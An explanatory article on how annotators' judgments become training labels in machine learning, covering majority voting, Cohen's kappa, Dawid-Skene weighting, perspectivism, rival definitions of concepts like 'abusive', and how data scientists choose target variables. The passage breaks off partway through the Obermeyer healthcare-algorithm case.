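# Participatory problem framing and multi-perspective annotation in machine learning

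## How many judgments become one label

Participatory problem framing and multi-perspective annotation are two ways of letting more people shape a machine-learning system. In participatory problem framing, developers and the people a system will affect decide together, at the start of a project, what the system is for and what it should predict. In multi-perspective annotation, several people judge the same comment, image or sound clip when the data is made, and the developers keep the judgments that differ. Supporters call this approach perspectivism. Both methods depart from a standard practice in which every example ends up with one label that counts as correct.

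### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, developers give a training program many examples with the answers they want, and the program adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model's answers match the given ones as closely as possible. To build a filter for abusive comments, developers might collect 50,000 comments, have people mark each one "abusive" or "not abusive", and train a model on most of them. Each comment is an item, the mark is its label, and the people who mark them are annotators. Annotators may be crowdworkers who take small paid tasks through an online marketplace, contractors, or specialists such as radiologists. They follow guidelines that define the categories and explain how to settle doubtful cases. The guidelines often fit on the screen beside the item for a crowdsourced task, but can run to many pages for a complex linguistic task.

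Developers test the finished model on items left out of training and count how often its answers match the labels. The labels therefore determine both what the model is trained to produce and how its success is measured. If the labels are skewed in one direction, the test will not reveal it, because the test labels are skewed the same way.

Labels in this role are usually called "ground truth". Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, found the phrase in an 1833 poem, where it meant a fundamental truth, and traced its technical use to military reconnaissance. CIA documents from 1964 use it for the actual conditions at a place surveyed from the air. Civilian remote sensing had the term by 1965, and computer science adopted it later. It suited aerial surveys fairly well, since an analyst who doubted an image could in principle send somebody to look, though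 errors in fieldwork sometimes made the "ground truth" false, according to a 1972 NASA report. In machine learning, the phrase covers datasets that people treat as containing the true values of some concept (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026, *Position*). Labels for abusive comments can't be checked by visiting a site, because they record one person's judgment or the result of merging several people's judgments.

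### The usual procedure

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) gives the fullest account of how annotators' judgments are merged into one label. It covers 591 papers introducing text datasets, about half of which involved human annotators or human checking.

A project starts with guidelines. Good practice is to test them on a small batch first, see where annotators have trouble, and revise, though only 22% of the papers with human annotation mention such a pilot. Several annotators then label each item separately, and the project leads calculate how far they agree. If agreement is lower than the leads want, they can rewrite the guidelines, retrain people, send a batch back, remove annotators who differ too often from the rest, or delete the items that caused the disagreement.

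What remains is to turn several labels into one. In a majority vote, the label that most annotators chose wins; a tied item goes to an extra annotator or out of the dataset. Among the datasets that needed this step, 34% used a majority vote, 14% had a skilled person pick the label by hand, and 1% used a statistical model of the annotators. For 46%, the papers gave no clear account of the method. These figures probably flatter the field, because the sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences. (One person also classified all the papers, so there is no agreement score for the survey itself.)

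After the vote, the losing labels usually disappear, so an item that split its annotators two to one looks the same as one on which all three agreed. Developers could publish every annotator's choice, as disaggregated labels, or the share of annotators who chose each category, known as a soft label, but a dataset with one column of answers is simpler to use. The loss can be permanent. A widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its compilers classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, which is a sensible precaution, but as Högberg and colleagues point out, the compilers kept no record of which ones those were.

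Majority voting can produce better labels than any annotator could supply alone, because independent mistakes tend to cancel. If each annotator gets an item right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. This calculation assumes that each item has a correct label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that assumption for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, where people mostly agree, but rejects it for many questions about language, including whether a comment is toxic.

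### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators chose the same label, but it can mislead badly. If two people each mark a random 5% of comments as abusive without reading any of them, they will agree on about 90% of the comments, nearly all of them labeled "not abusive".

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

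Chance agreement is how often two annotators would be expected to agree if each labeled the same share of items "abusive" as they actually did, but chose those items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Take two annotators, A and B, who label the same 100 comments:

| | B: abusive | B: not abusive | Total |
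|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abusive** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **A: not abusive** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 40 = 70 comments, so observed agreement is 0.70. A calls half the comments abusive and B calls 40% abusive. By chance, both would say "abusive" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of the comments, and both would say "not abusive" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Chance agreement is therefore 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

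Whether 0.40 is good enough is a matter of convention. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale puts it at the top of the "fair" band, just below "moderate". Klie and colleagues call such bands arbitrary and without theoretical foundation, and they found that about half of the reported agreement values came with no interpretation.

Kappa also doesn't show why annotators differ. Suppose that A and B rank all 100 comments identically from mildest to worst, but A has a lower threshold and flags the worst 50, while B flags only the worst 40. They agree on 90 comments, and kappa is 0.80. All of their disagreement comes from the difference in thresholds. Two annotators who share a threshold but make a few careless mistakes could produce a similar kappa, and the remedy for them would be quite different.

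*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, argues that agreement measures such as kappa reward projects for removing divergent annotators or labels, so that an enforced consensus passes for good data. That temptation is real, but the review goes too far in saying that high agreement *requires* such removal, since clearer guidelines and better training also raise it. However, training can raise kappa either by clearing up misunderstandings or by teaching annotators to set aside views they actually hold, and the score doesn't show which happened.

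### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote gives every annotator the same say. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how far to trust each one, even when nobody knows the right answers beforehand. The procedure is a loop:

1. Guess the correct label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with those guesses, and work out how often that annotator picks each category when the guess is "abusive" and when it is "not abusive".
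3. Estimate the correct labels again, this time giving each annotator's choice the weight that these error rates justify.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The result can overturn a majority. Suppose the loop has settled on an accuracy of 90% for A and 60% each for B and C, for both abusive and non-abusive comments. A labels a comment abusive, and B and C disagree. The probability of that combination of answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the comment is abusive and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is not. If both labels were equally likely to begin with, the odds are four to one for "abusive", so A's label is chosen.

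Researchers have applied the method to many kinds of material. *DAiSEE* (2016) uses it to merge labels for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration in a collection of video snippets. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses it to merge two language models' classifications of code comments, starting the loop from 400 human labels. A majority vote could not have resolved disagreements between only two annotators.

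Statistical aggregation is in theory an improvement on voting, and in several comparisons it has produced better labels, although Klie and colleagues also report one project where voting did better. The gain depends on strong assumptions, which *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists: each annotator behaves the same way throughout, an item affects the annotator's answer only through its true label, and annotators err independently.

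Dawid-Skene, like the majority vote, assumes that each item has one true label. An annotator's reliability can then only mean how closely their labels match those the procedure infers, and it infers them from the annotators' own labels, usually starting with what most of them said. The calculation therefore treats someone who consistently reads a certain kind of comment differently from the others as someone who consistently gets it wrong. Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy because it treats an annotator as an instrument with a fault to calibrate away. The criticism applies when annotators disagree because they see things differently, but a project should still correct for an annotator who clicks at random to get paid.

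### Why annotators disagree

So the source of a disagreement matters. Some disagreements are mistakes, and outvoting or correcting them loses nothing. People get tired, hit the wrong key or miss a "not". If the same annotator labels an item differently a week later, a mistake is a reasonable guess, but people can also be inconsistent on hard cases. Radiologists, for example, sometimes reach different conclusions when they read the same image a second time.

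Other disagreements arise because the project leads left a gap in the guidelines. If the guidelines do not explain how to label an insult quoted in order to condemn it, one annotator will call it abusive and another will not, and each will probably do so consistently. Neither is breaking the instructions. Taking a vote would settle a policy question by accident, so it would be better to rewrite the guidelines and relabel the affected items.

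Some items support more than one reading. "Nice work, genius" may be praise or mockery, and nobody can be sure without the rest of the conversation. More context sometimes resolves the ambiguity, but some items remain ambiguous however much context there is.

Finally, even careful annotators who understand an item in the same way can judge it differently, because they hold different values or have had different experiences. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) warn that merging labels hides these differences, which can be systematic and related to annotators' social and cultural backgrounds.

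Plank uses "human label variation" for disagreement in which more than one answer is plausible, and "error" for things like lapses of attention. Plank lists telling the two apart as an open problem, and disagreement on a single item can have several causes at once.

One comment from a well-known dataset shows how tangled it can get. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, had 82 annotators label about 58,000 comments from the discussion site Reddit with any of 27 emotions, or "neutral". Three annotators saw each comment, and two more joined if no emotion had at least two takers. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, picks out this one: "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators gave five different answers:

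- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

To reduce noise before training their model, Demszky and colleagues dropped every emotion that only one annotator had chosen. Two of the five annotators had chosen "approval", so it became the comment's only label.

Slips seem unlikely to explain much of this disagreement. The guidelines may have contributed, since approval, gratitude and relief overlap and 27 definitions are hard to keep apart. Missing context surely contributed too. Annotators were asked to identify what the *writer* was expressing, but they saw neither the writer's name nor the forum, so they could not tell what the writer had been waiting for. There may even be a true answer here, which the writer could have given, but the annotators' vote took its place.

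The effect extends well beyond one comment. Kucharski compared individual annotators with the merged labels and found that most matched them poorly. The model that Demszky and colleagues trained on those labels scored 0.46 on F1, a measure of predictive performance that runs from 0 to 1, yet it predicted the merged labels better than 87% of the annotators did. The model had trained on the output of the merging rule and the annotators had not, so its higher score doesn't show that it understands emotion better than people do. These comparisons were possible only because Demszky and colleagues released every annotator's labels.

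### A comment that divides its readers

The GoEmotions comment mixes several causes, so a simpler, invented example with only one cause is useful. Later sections return to this example.

A comment targets a group that makes up 20% of the population. Everyone reads it carefully and understands it. In the targeted group, 80% of people find it abusive, compared with 30% of everyone else. In a population of 1,000, that is 160 of the group's 200 members and 240 of the other 800. Together they are 400 people, or 40% of the population, so the majority label is "not abusive".

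The label correctly records the majority judgment, and no one made a mistake. Yet four out of five people in the targeted group would give the opposite label, and nothing in the finished dataset shows this. A model trained on the label learns to let such comments through. If it flags one anyway, the test counts that as an error.

Hiring more annotators does not help, because it only makes the "not abusive" label more consistent. With three annotators drawn at random from the population, the vote comes out "abusive" about 35% of the time, so the label depends partly on who happens to be drawn. With 25 annotators the figure falls to about 15%, and with 101 to about 2%. "Not abusive" may still be the right label for some purposes, such as predicting how a typical member of the public would react. But if the aim is to protect the people whom the comment targets, it is hard to see why the other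 80% of the population should decide the label just because they are the majority.

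## One task, several valid definitions

Suppose two teams label the invented comment that most of the targeted group, but only a minority of the public, find abusive. The first team counts a comment as abusive if most of the public find it so, and therefore labels this one "not abusive". The second team goes by the majority of the targeted group instead, and labels it "abusive". Both teams have the same judgments and count them correctly, so they differ only over what "abusive" means. A majority vote among annotators drawn from the public applies the first team's definition, even if nobody chose it.

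Conceptual pluralism is the view that a task's central concept can have several valid definitions, each yielding its own ground truth. It concerns which question annotators are answering, as well as how their answers differ.

### Disagreeing about the item or about the definition

Two annotators may share a definition but disagree about whether an item fits it. One published definition of hate speech is abusive speech that targets a group characteristic, such as ethnic origin or religion. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) calls the sentence "the refugees will live off our money" generalizing and maybe unfair, but leaves open whether it is hate speech. Annotators who accept the definition could disagree about whether the sentence is abusive, or whether being a refugee is the kind of characteristic it covers. Guidelines with a few worked examples about refugees would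 probably settle most such cases.

In other cases the annotators use different definitions. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) defines abusive language as hurtful language that "harms, insults, demeans, or intimidates individuals or groups", and excludes attacks on concepts. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech and abuse datasets in African languages, includes a looser definition in its prompts for language models. The prompts define abusive and offensive language as using words "in an inappropriate way", which may include swearing, and neutral language as containing no bad language.

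The comment "Daylight saving time is bullshit" attacks a concept rather than a person or group, so it is not abusive under the first definition. Under the second, the swear word means it can't be neutral, and it isn't hate speech either, so it is abusive.

Definitions also differ on whether intent matters. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) reports that abusive language has a strong component of intent, while offensive language is a broader category. A comment that hurts people because its writer repeated a slur without knowing it was one would meet a definition based on harm but not one based on intent.

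A team can get some idea of why its annotators disagree by giving them all the same written definition and having them label the items again. If the gap between two groups of annotators closes, they had probably been working from different definitions. If it stays, they are applying the same definition differently. Neither result shows which definition the team should have written down.

### Four levels between an idea and a label

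Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a scheme from the social sciences that keeps the two disagreements apart. It has four levels:

- The **background concept** is everything people mean by a word, including meanings that conflict.
- The **systematized concept** is one explicit definition, precise enough to tie the word to things people can observe.
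- The **measurement instruments** are the means of applying that definition, such as annotation guidelines, a trained classifier or a rule for combining scores.
- The **measurements** are the labels or scores that come out.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematize it, a team might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a set of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The measure of demeaning text is then the number of times these patterns occur. Next, the team builds its instruments by deciding whether sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers will do the counting, writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and running pilots. Finally, it applies the instruments to a sample of text and checks whether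 the results can be trusted.

Problems can arise at either of the middle levels. Somebody with a disability might point out that the definition omits a common pattern, calling disabled people "inspirational". Better counting would not answer that objection. An auditor might instead find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total, in which case the code needs fixing but the definition can stay. Wallach and colleagues call the first kind of dispute conceptual and the second operational. They want the definition in writing partly because users, policymakers and members of marginalized communities can debate it, while few of them can critique a scoring script.

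Here is the daylight saving comment at each level. The instruments are invented for illustration:

| Level | Team using the first definition | Team using the second definition |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "abusive" | The same |
| Systematized concept | Language that hurts a person or group | Inappropriate language, including swearing |
| Measurement instrument | Annotators identify who is attacked, then vote | Annotators look for swearing and insults, then vote |
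| Measurement | Not abusive | Abusive |

If someone showed only the last row to an engineer, it would look as though one team had made a mistake.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype. The resulting labels mix several definitions in unknown proportions, which is worse than using any one of them consistently.

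The levels overlap in practice. A rule for combining votes is an instrument, but in the example of the two teams, changing whose votes count also changed the definition. A team that treats the voting rule as a technical detail can therefore settle a disagreement about the definition without noticing.

### How common rival definitions are

Political scientists who count protests have the same problem. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) compares four codebooks in real use, which differ on whether violence by protesters counts, how many people a protest requires, and whether online protests qualify. The correct label for the sentence "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses" therefore depends on the codebook. According to the paper, none of the definitions is "more accurate" than the others, because they serve different applications.

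The choice of definition also matters when a language model does the labeling. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) tested Gemma, Qwen and Sonnet, and found that switching the prompt to a competing definition changed more labels than rewording the same definition, for every concept and every model. Some individual results are unreliable, though. In one batch of 50 texts, Sonnet labeled every text "indeterminate" on the first run and every text "exclude" when the researchers repeated the identical prompt. Some of the apparent sensitivity to definitions must be instability of this kind, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the direction was consistent across models.

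For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The main text reports that 47.8% of these definitions were contested and the rest widely agreed. The appendix instead lists 225 as contested, 203 as widely agreed and 27 as not defined, which would make about 53% of the definitions contested, but these counts add up to 455, ten more than the number of benchmarks. Around half of the definitions are contested in either version, and "harmlessness" is a typical contested concept.

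The reviewers' judgments varied too. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement across all the questions averaged 0.52 on a statistic related to Cohen's kappa. A count of contested definitions also shows only that people disagree about them. All but one of the definitions could be wrong, so the claim that several are *valid* needs a separate argument.

### The choices behind a ground truth

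Högberg and colleagues point out that before any label exists, somebody has decided where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, what the possible labels are and who assigns them. Different decisions would have led to a different dataset for the same task, so they write of "a ground truth", one of many that a project could have built. They argue that researchers should report these choices and, where they can, build more than one ground truth and compare a model's results on each.

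In the clearest example from Högberg and colleagues, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Much of the improvement may come from the easier task, since confusing two types of terrain no longer counts as an error if they now share a class. Whether that matters depends on the use. For people choosing a rover's landing site, merging two textures that are equally safe to drive on would do no harm, but merging firm ground with sand that traps wheels could lead to the loss of the rover. Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing what it is for.

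However, this case supports a weaker claim than the abuse case does. The 5 classes are a coarser version of the 14, so a team that keeps the detailed labels can always merge them later. Merging can't reconcile the two definitions of "abusive", because they lead to opposite labels for the same comment.

Another of their examples shows that some tasks have only one good definition, even though people construct every ground truth. A catalog of fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if one image showed the spot without it and a later image showed it there. A recent crater with no earlier image would probably have ended up as "not fresh". Högberg and colleagues treat this as further evidence that ground truths are constructed. They are right, but the crater still formed on a particular date, which nobody disputes in principle, and the label is an imperfect measurement of that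 fact because the data are poor.

### Keeping several perspectives

Much of the current interest in plural labels began with annotators, not definitions. Plank brought together scattered work on "hard cases", "inherent disagreement" and "subjectivity" under the name human label variation. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all hold. In one example, the question "Hey. Everything ok?" gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which a careful reader could defend reading as either yes or no. Plank also cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data, and an older suggestion that "acceptable" may be a more useful notion for such tasks than "right".

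If two answers to the same question can both be valid, two versions of the question might be too. But Plank's argument would apply even if everyone used the same definition.

The best-known program for acting on such variation is perspectivism, which Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) set out in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a later version in 2023. The 2021 paper calls the approach weak perspectivism when a team collects several people's judgments but then reduces them to one label per item, by vote or discussion. In strong perspectivism, the team keeps all the labels through model training or testing.

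Three annotators and a majority vote would satisfy the weak form, so most of the single-label practice that perspectivists criticize already qualifies, although a team that also publishes the individual labels at least lets others go further. The line between the weak and strong forms is also unclear. Basile and colleagues describe one simple method, repeating an item in the training data once for each label it received, as strong in their text but list it as weak in their table.

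Basile and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from subjective to objective, with neither end fully attainable, and suggest that a task's position should help decide which form to use. Agreement among annotators is a poor guide to that position. In one study they cite, pathologists grading ovarian cancer reached a kappa of only 0.25, but this hardly shows that a tumor's grade is a matter of perspective. The slides may be hard to read, and for such tasks they suggest giving more weight to the most reliable experts.

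*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) statistically splits annotation disagreement into parts due to the item, the annotator, the occasion, and the relation between them. A team could use this to see whether a few ambiguous items cause most of the disagreement. But the method does not settle the ethical choice between consensus and pluralism, as the paper acknowledges in its impact statement.

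Even under strong perspectivism, researchers usually take the list of categories as given. To address this, Basile and colleagues recommend letting annotators choose "none of these" or report that the available labels are inadequate. A team can easily add these options to a form, but deciding what to do when many annotators choose them is harder.

### When the categories are the problem

Suppose a platform collects 1,000 judgments of every comment, each either "abusive" or "not abusive", and publishes all of them. One annotator thinks a comment is not abusive in itself, but that remarks like it drive people out of a conversation when they see them every day. Another thinks the same comment is fine between friends but vicious from a stranger. Both have to pick one of the two labels, so the published votes don't record either view.

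Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this sort of loss ontological flattening. "Ontology" here means a system's working assumptions about what exists, what it can measure and what counts as evidence. Flattening turns a contested, context-dependent meaning into a fixed technical category and then treats the category as neutral. Mushkani sets four conditions for diagnosing it:

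1. The original concept is contested, or depends on context or history.
2. The system fixes it as a restricted category, a stand-in measure, a rule for combining judgments, or a target score.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context disappears, or the system treats it as noise.
4. The people affected have no real means of contesting or revising the choice.

Every model has to simplify. To distinguish ordinary simplification from flattening, Mushkani accepts a simplification if its scope is limited, the reasons for it are recorded, known alternatives and dissent are preserved, and affected people can seek revision or appeal.

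One of Mushkani's cases is a model that predicts how inclusive a street is. Twelve people rated 60 locations on 20 streets, and the project then ran the trained model on about 45,000 street images. In discussions, participants connected inclusivity with accessibility, activity, acceptance, safety and belonging. A photograph shows some of these badly and others not at all, so the model can drift toward whatever makes a street look attractive. Adding raters from every part of the city would not help much. Even if they scored the same photograph differently and the project preserved every score, they could not use a score to object that acceptance isn't visible in a photograph. Mushkani makes a similar point about a dataset of public-space images whose criteria came from local people.

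Keeping many opinions within a fixed set of categories therefore does not prevent flattening, because people who join after the categories are fixed can only fill them in. But this argument depends on reading the third condition broadly, so that "disagreement" includes disagreement *about the categories*, as Mushkani evidently intends. On a strict reading, a dataset that preserves every vote has not erased disagreement, so the diagnosis does not apply to it.

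The fourth condition also has an odd consequence. Two platforms could use identical labels and models, and only the one without an appeals process would count as flattening. That makes sense if the complaint is about power, but it means nobody can detect flattening by inspecting a dataset. The evidence is also limited so far. Mushkani's three cases come from closely related projects and illustrate the idea, but the paper does not prove that giving people a say over categories leads to better systems.

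### Whether there is a true answer at all

Everything so far allows for a correct label once a definition is fixed. Many researchers have conceded that a true target, the computational form of ground truth, may not exist for some tasks. In *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, Yang (2026) goes further and proposes assuming that there is no such target out in the world that everyone could consult. The idea came from medical tasks in which the thing to be found had no clear boundary. Yang then extended it to machine learning in general, as a stance that researchers can adopt even where a target physically exists.

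In place of one true target, Yang gives each item a set of at least two "inaccurate" ones, which experts and non-experts can both help to produce. Write t* for the underlying target and SF(t*) for all the facts that would describe it. Each inaccurate target tₙ captures only some of them:

SF(tₙ) ⊂ SF(t*)

Together, the inaccurate targets may cover some or all of the facts about t*. For example, if the task is to outline a tumor with a fuzzy edge, one target might mark the dense core and another the surrounding area that is probably also tumor.

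The formula refers to t*, whose existence Yang denies. Yang answers that t* is only a conceptual reference, which the algorithms never use. That deals with the practical worry, but "partial" and "inaccurate" still have to be relative to something. The formula also fits complementary views much better than conflicting ones. "Daylight saving time is bullshit" is abusive under one definition and not under another, and those two labels can't both belong to a consistent set of facts about one target.

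Yang's practical test was to find bicycle lanes in street images. The researchers treated themselves as non-experts and assumed that, for them, no true target existed. But city officials usually know where the bicycle lanes are. The test may usefully show that people can make progress without access to the right answer, but it can't show that no right answer exists.

It is easier to defend the narrower thesis that some tasks have no true target until somebody chooses a definition. No fact about the daylight saving comment makes it abusive or not abusive in general. But under a definition that excludes attacks on concepts, it is plainly not abusive, and an annotator who labels it abusive has made a mistake. The narrower thesis therefore still lets us distinguish variation from error, which would be hard if no label were ever correct.

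### Does anything go?

Jaton (2024), in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary", and Högberg and colleagues also describe aspects of them as arbitrary. These descriptions can raise the worry that, if people construct every ground truth, a team is free to pick whichever it likes, including the one on which its model scores best.

A concept can have several acceptable definitions and still have many unacceptable ones. If a team defined a comment as abusive when it contains an even number of letters, annotators would agree perfectly, but the definition would be worthless because the number of letters has nothing to do with abuse.

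One way to judge a definition is by its purpose. Lawmakers, social scientists and social media companies have all defined hate speech, and *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) finds that their goals drive their approaches. The mushroom dataset that groups unknown species with the poisonous ones uses a definition that is good for deciding what to eat but bad for studying toxins. Philosophers who work on revising concepts make similar arguments. *On Pluralism and Conceptual Engineering* (Belleri, 2021) discusses a proposal to stop counting roe deer as deer in hunting regulations, so that hunters would leave them alone. One critic objects that people would lose knowledge, since "roe deer are deer" would become false. Another philosopher suggests having two concepts, one for hunting law and one for zoology.

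Definitions also have to pass tests of validity. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, several of which can count against a definition even if the team that wrote it prefers it. If a team's "abuse" labels matched a simple list of swear words almost perfectly, that would suggest the team was measuring profanity. If the definition missed the polite insults that people in the targeted group complain about most, it would leave out a central part of what they mean by abuse.

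The third test is whether people can revise the definition when it doesn't work for them. Mushkani wants decisions to rest on "provisional consensus", with public reasons, recorded dissent and a way to reopen the question. Mushkani also rules out some views. For instance, a model of public space should not use a notion of safety under which the presence of marginalized people counts as a risk.

These tests give grounds for rejecting some definitions, so not every definition is as good as any other. They are less useful for choosing among the definitions that pass. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive answer to how valid is valid enough. Openness to revision improves the procedure but does not determine what the outcome should be. Mushkani excludes views because they deny other people equal standing. That may well be right, but it depends on a commitment to equal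 rights that pluralism does not itself provide.

A critic could also say that the two definitions of "abusive" are about different things. Belleri distinguishes three positions: rival concepts may each capture an aspect of one subject, only one of them may be correct, or they may describe separate subjects that share a name. The third seems plausible for the daylight saving comment. Renaming one category "profanity" and the other "attacks on people" would resolve most of the dispute. In such cases, what looked like one task with several valid definitions is two tasks that need different names.

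Renaming works less well when a single decision depends on the word. Zoologists and hunters can each have their own concept of deer because they rarely need to act on both at once. A platform that removes abusive comments must either remove a comment or leave it up. The people the comment targets want protection, other users want room to speak bluntly, and the company may mostly want fewer complaints. Judging the definition by its purpose then requires deciding whose purpose should count. Belleri describes views on which competing goals are equally valuable, or on which no fact settles how they rank. If either view is right, evidence about the comment or its readers cannot settle which definition to use.

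## Deciding with affected people what to predict

When evidence cannot settle what "abusive" should mean on a platform, it matters who decides. Project teams seldom frame the question this way. A company usually starts with a loose aim, such as making its discussions less hostile, and someone then has to turn it into a measurable quantity that a model can predict, called the target variable.

The platform could predict the label most annotators would give a comment, the share of the targeted group who would find it abusive, the chance that somebody reports it, or the chance that people who see it stop posting. Each would produce a different filter. Reports are the easiest to use because the platform already stores them, but people who have given up on the site do not file any.

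According to *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), choosing a target also involves choosing which inputs the model may use and which cases it will make predictions about, called the "prediction universe". In one of the paper's examples, a lender who cares about "creditworthiness" predicts the probability that a borrower will miss a payment. People can dispute that substitution before anyone trains a model.

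### How data scientists choose a target

The best-known account of these choices comes from Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, which they call DataVector. One of its subsidiaries, "CarCorp", collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Over several months, "quality" changed its meaning:

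1. The business team agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so a good lead was somebody whom a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules, so the target became whether a *particular* dealer would finance a particular person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they could not predict decisions they had so little data on.
3. Credit scores weigh heavily in those decisions, so the team set out to predict credit scores. CarCorp had them for only about 10% of its leads, as ranges that overlapped from one supplier to the next.
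4. Market research and industry lore suggested that approval became much likelier above a score of 500. The target shrank to a yes-or-no question: is this person's score above 500?

The last step simplified the task but created a new difficulty. Many records gave only a range of 476 to 525, which fell on both sides of the line, and the best models sorted these people only slightly better than chance. Free tax data did not help, the team decided against buying commercial data, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later blamed the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another, a different problem from the one the managers had started with.

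Each step made sense given the one before, but nobody seems to have asked what the people looking for a car would count as a good match. They might have said a loan they could afford to repay, which is not the same as one a dealer will approve. Passi and Barocas observed similar dynamics in the company's other projects and conclude that teams rarely consider ethics explicitly when they formulate a problem.

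One company might be unusual, so Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described how they had picked a target in a past project, then worked through an invented case, such as choosing an outcome to stand for a student being "academically at-risk". "Bricolage" means making something out of whatever is at hand, and it describes the interviewees' accounts well. They started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it was good enough. Guerdan and colleagues identify five ways of adjusting it:

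| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from a similar project | Predicting whether an applicant's college grade average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes into one | Measuring "work ethic" from grades and test scores together |
| Swapping | Replaces an outcome that causes trouble | Predicting kidney problems in diabetics because heart problems were hard to predict |
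| Bridging | Predicts a cheap outcome and checks it against a scarce, better one | Using performance on an early lesson to stand for reading ability, then checking it against the few test scores available |
| Refining | Adjusts the definition in small steps | Revising the definition of an animal disease with vets 20 to 30 times |

The interviewees weighed five criteria: whether the target measured the intended thing (its validity), how well a model could predict it, how simple it was, whether it would carry over to other sites, and what resources it would require. Several had a hard cutoff for predictive performance but were flexible about validity. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance comes as a single number, while validity takes judgment and several kinds of evidence. Targets are therefore likely to shift toward whatever the available data can predict.

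The "work ethic" measure shows what can go wrong. The data scientist predicted students' grades from their test scores and then took the difference:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

The formula gives a negative work-ethic score to students whose grades are lower than their test scores predict. Some evidence supported the measure, since students with negative scores were also more willing to copy homework, and its predictions matched who later stayed in college. But a student who works nights or looks after a sick parent may also get lower grades than their test scores predict, and the formula would count that as a poor work ethic. Students could probably have pointed out this problem in a first meeting.

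Guerdan and colleagues recruited a small sample from their own professional networks, so the study can't show how common each strategy is. The interviewees did have some help from experts in the field. The vets helped define the animal diseases, and former teachers explained why an essay had received its score. But these experts were not the people whom the models score.

### When cost stands in for illness

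A case from American healthcare shows how much can depend on what an algorithm predicts. Some health systems run programs that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). Patients above the 97th percentile of risk entered the program automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

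The purpose was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict their total medical costs in the coming year. To test it for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

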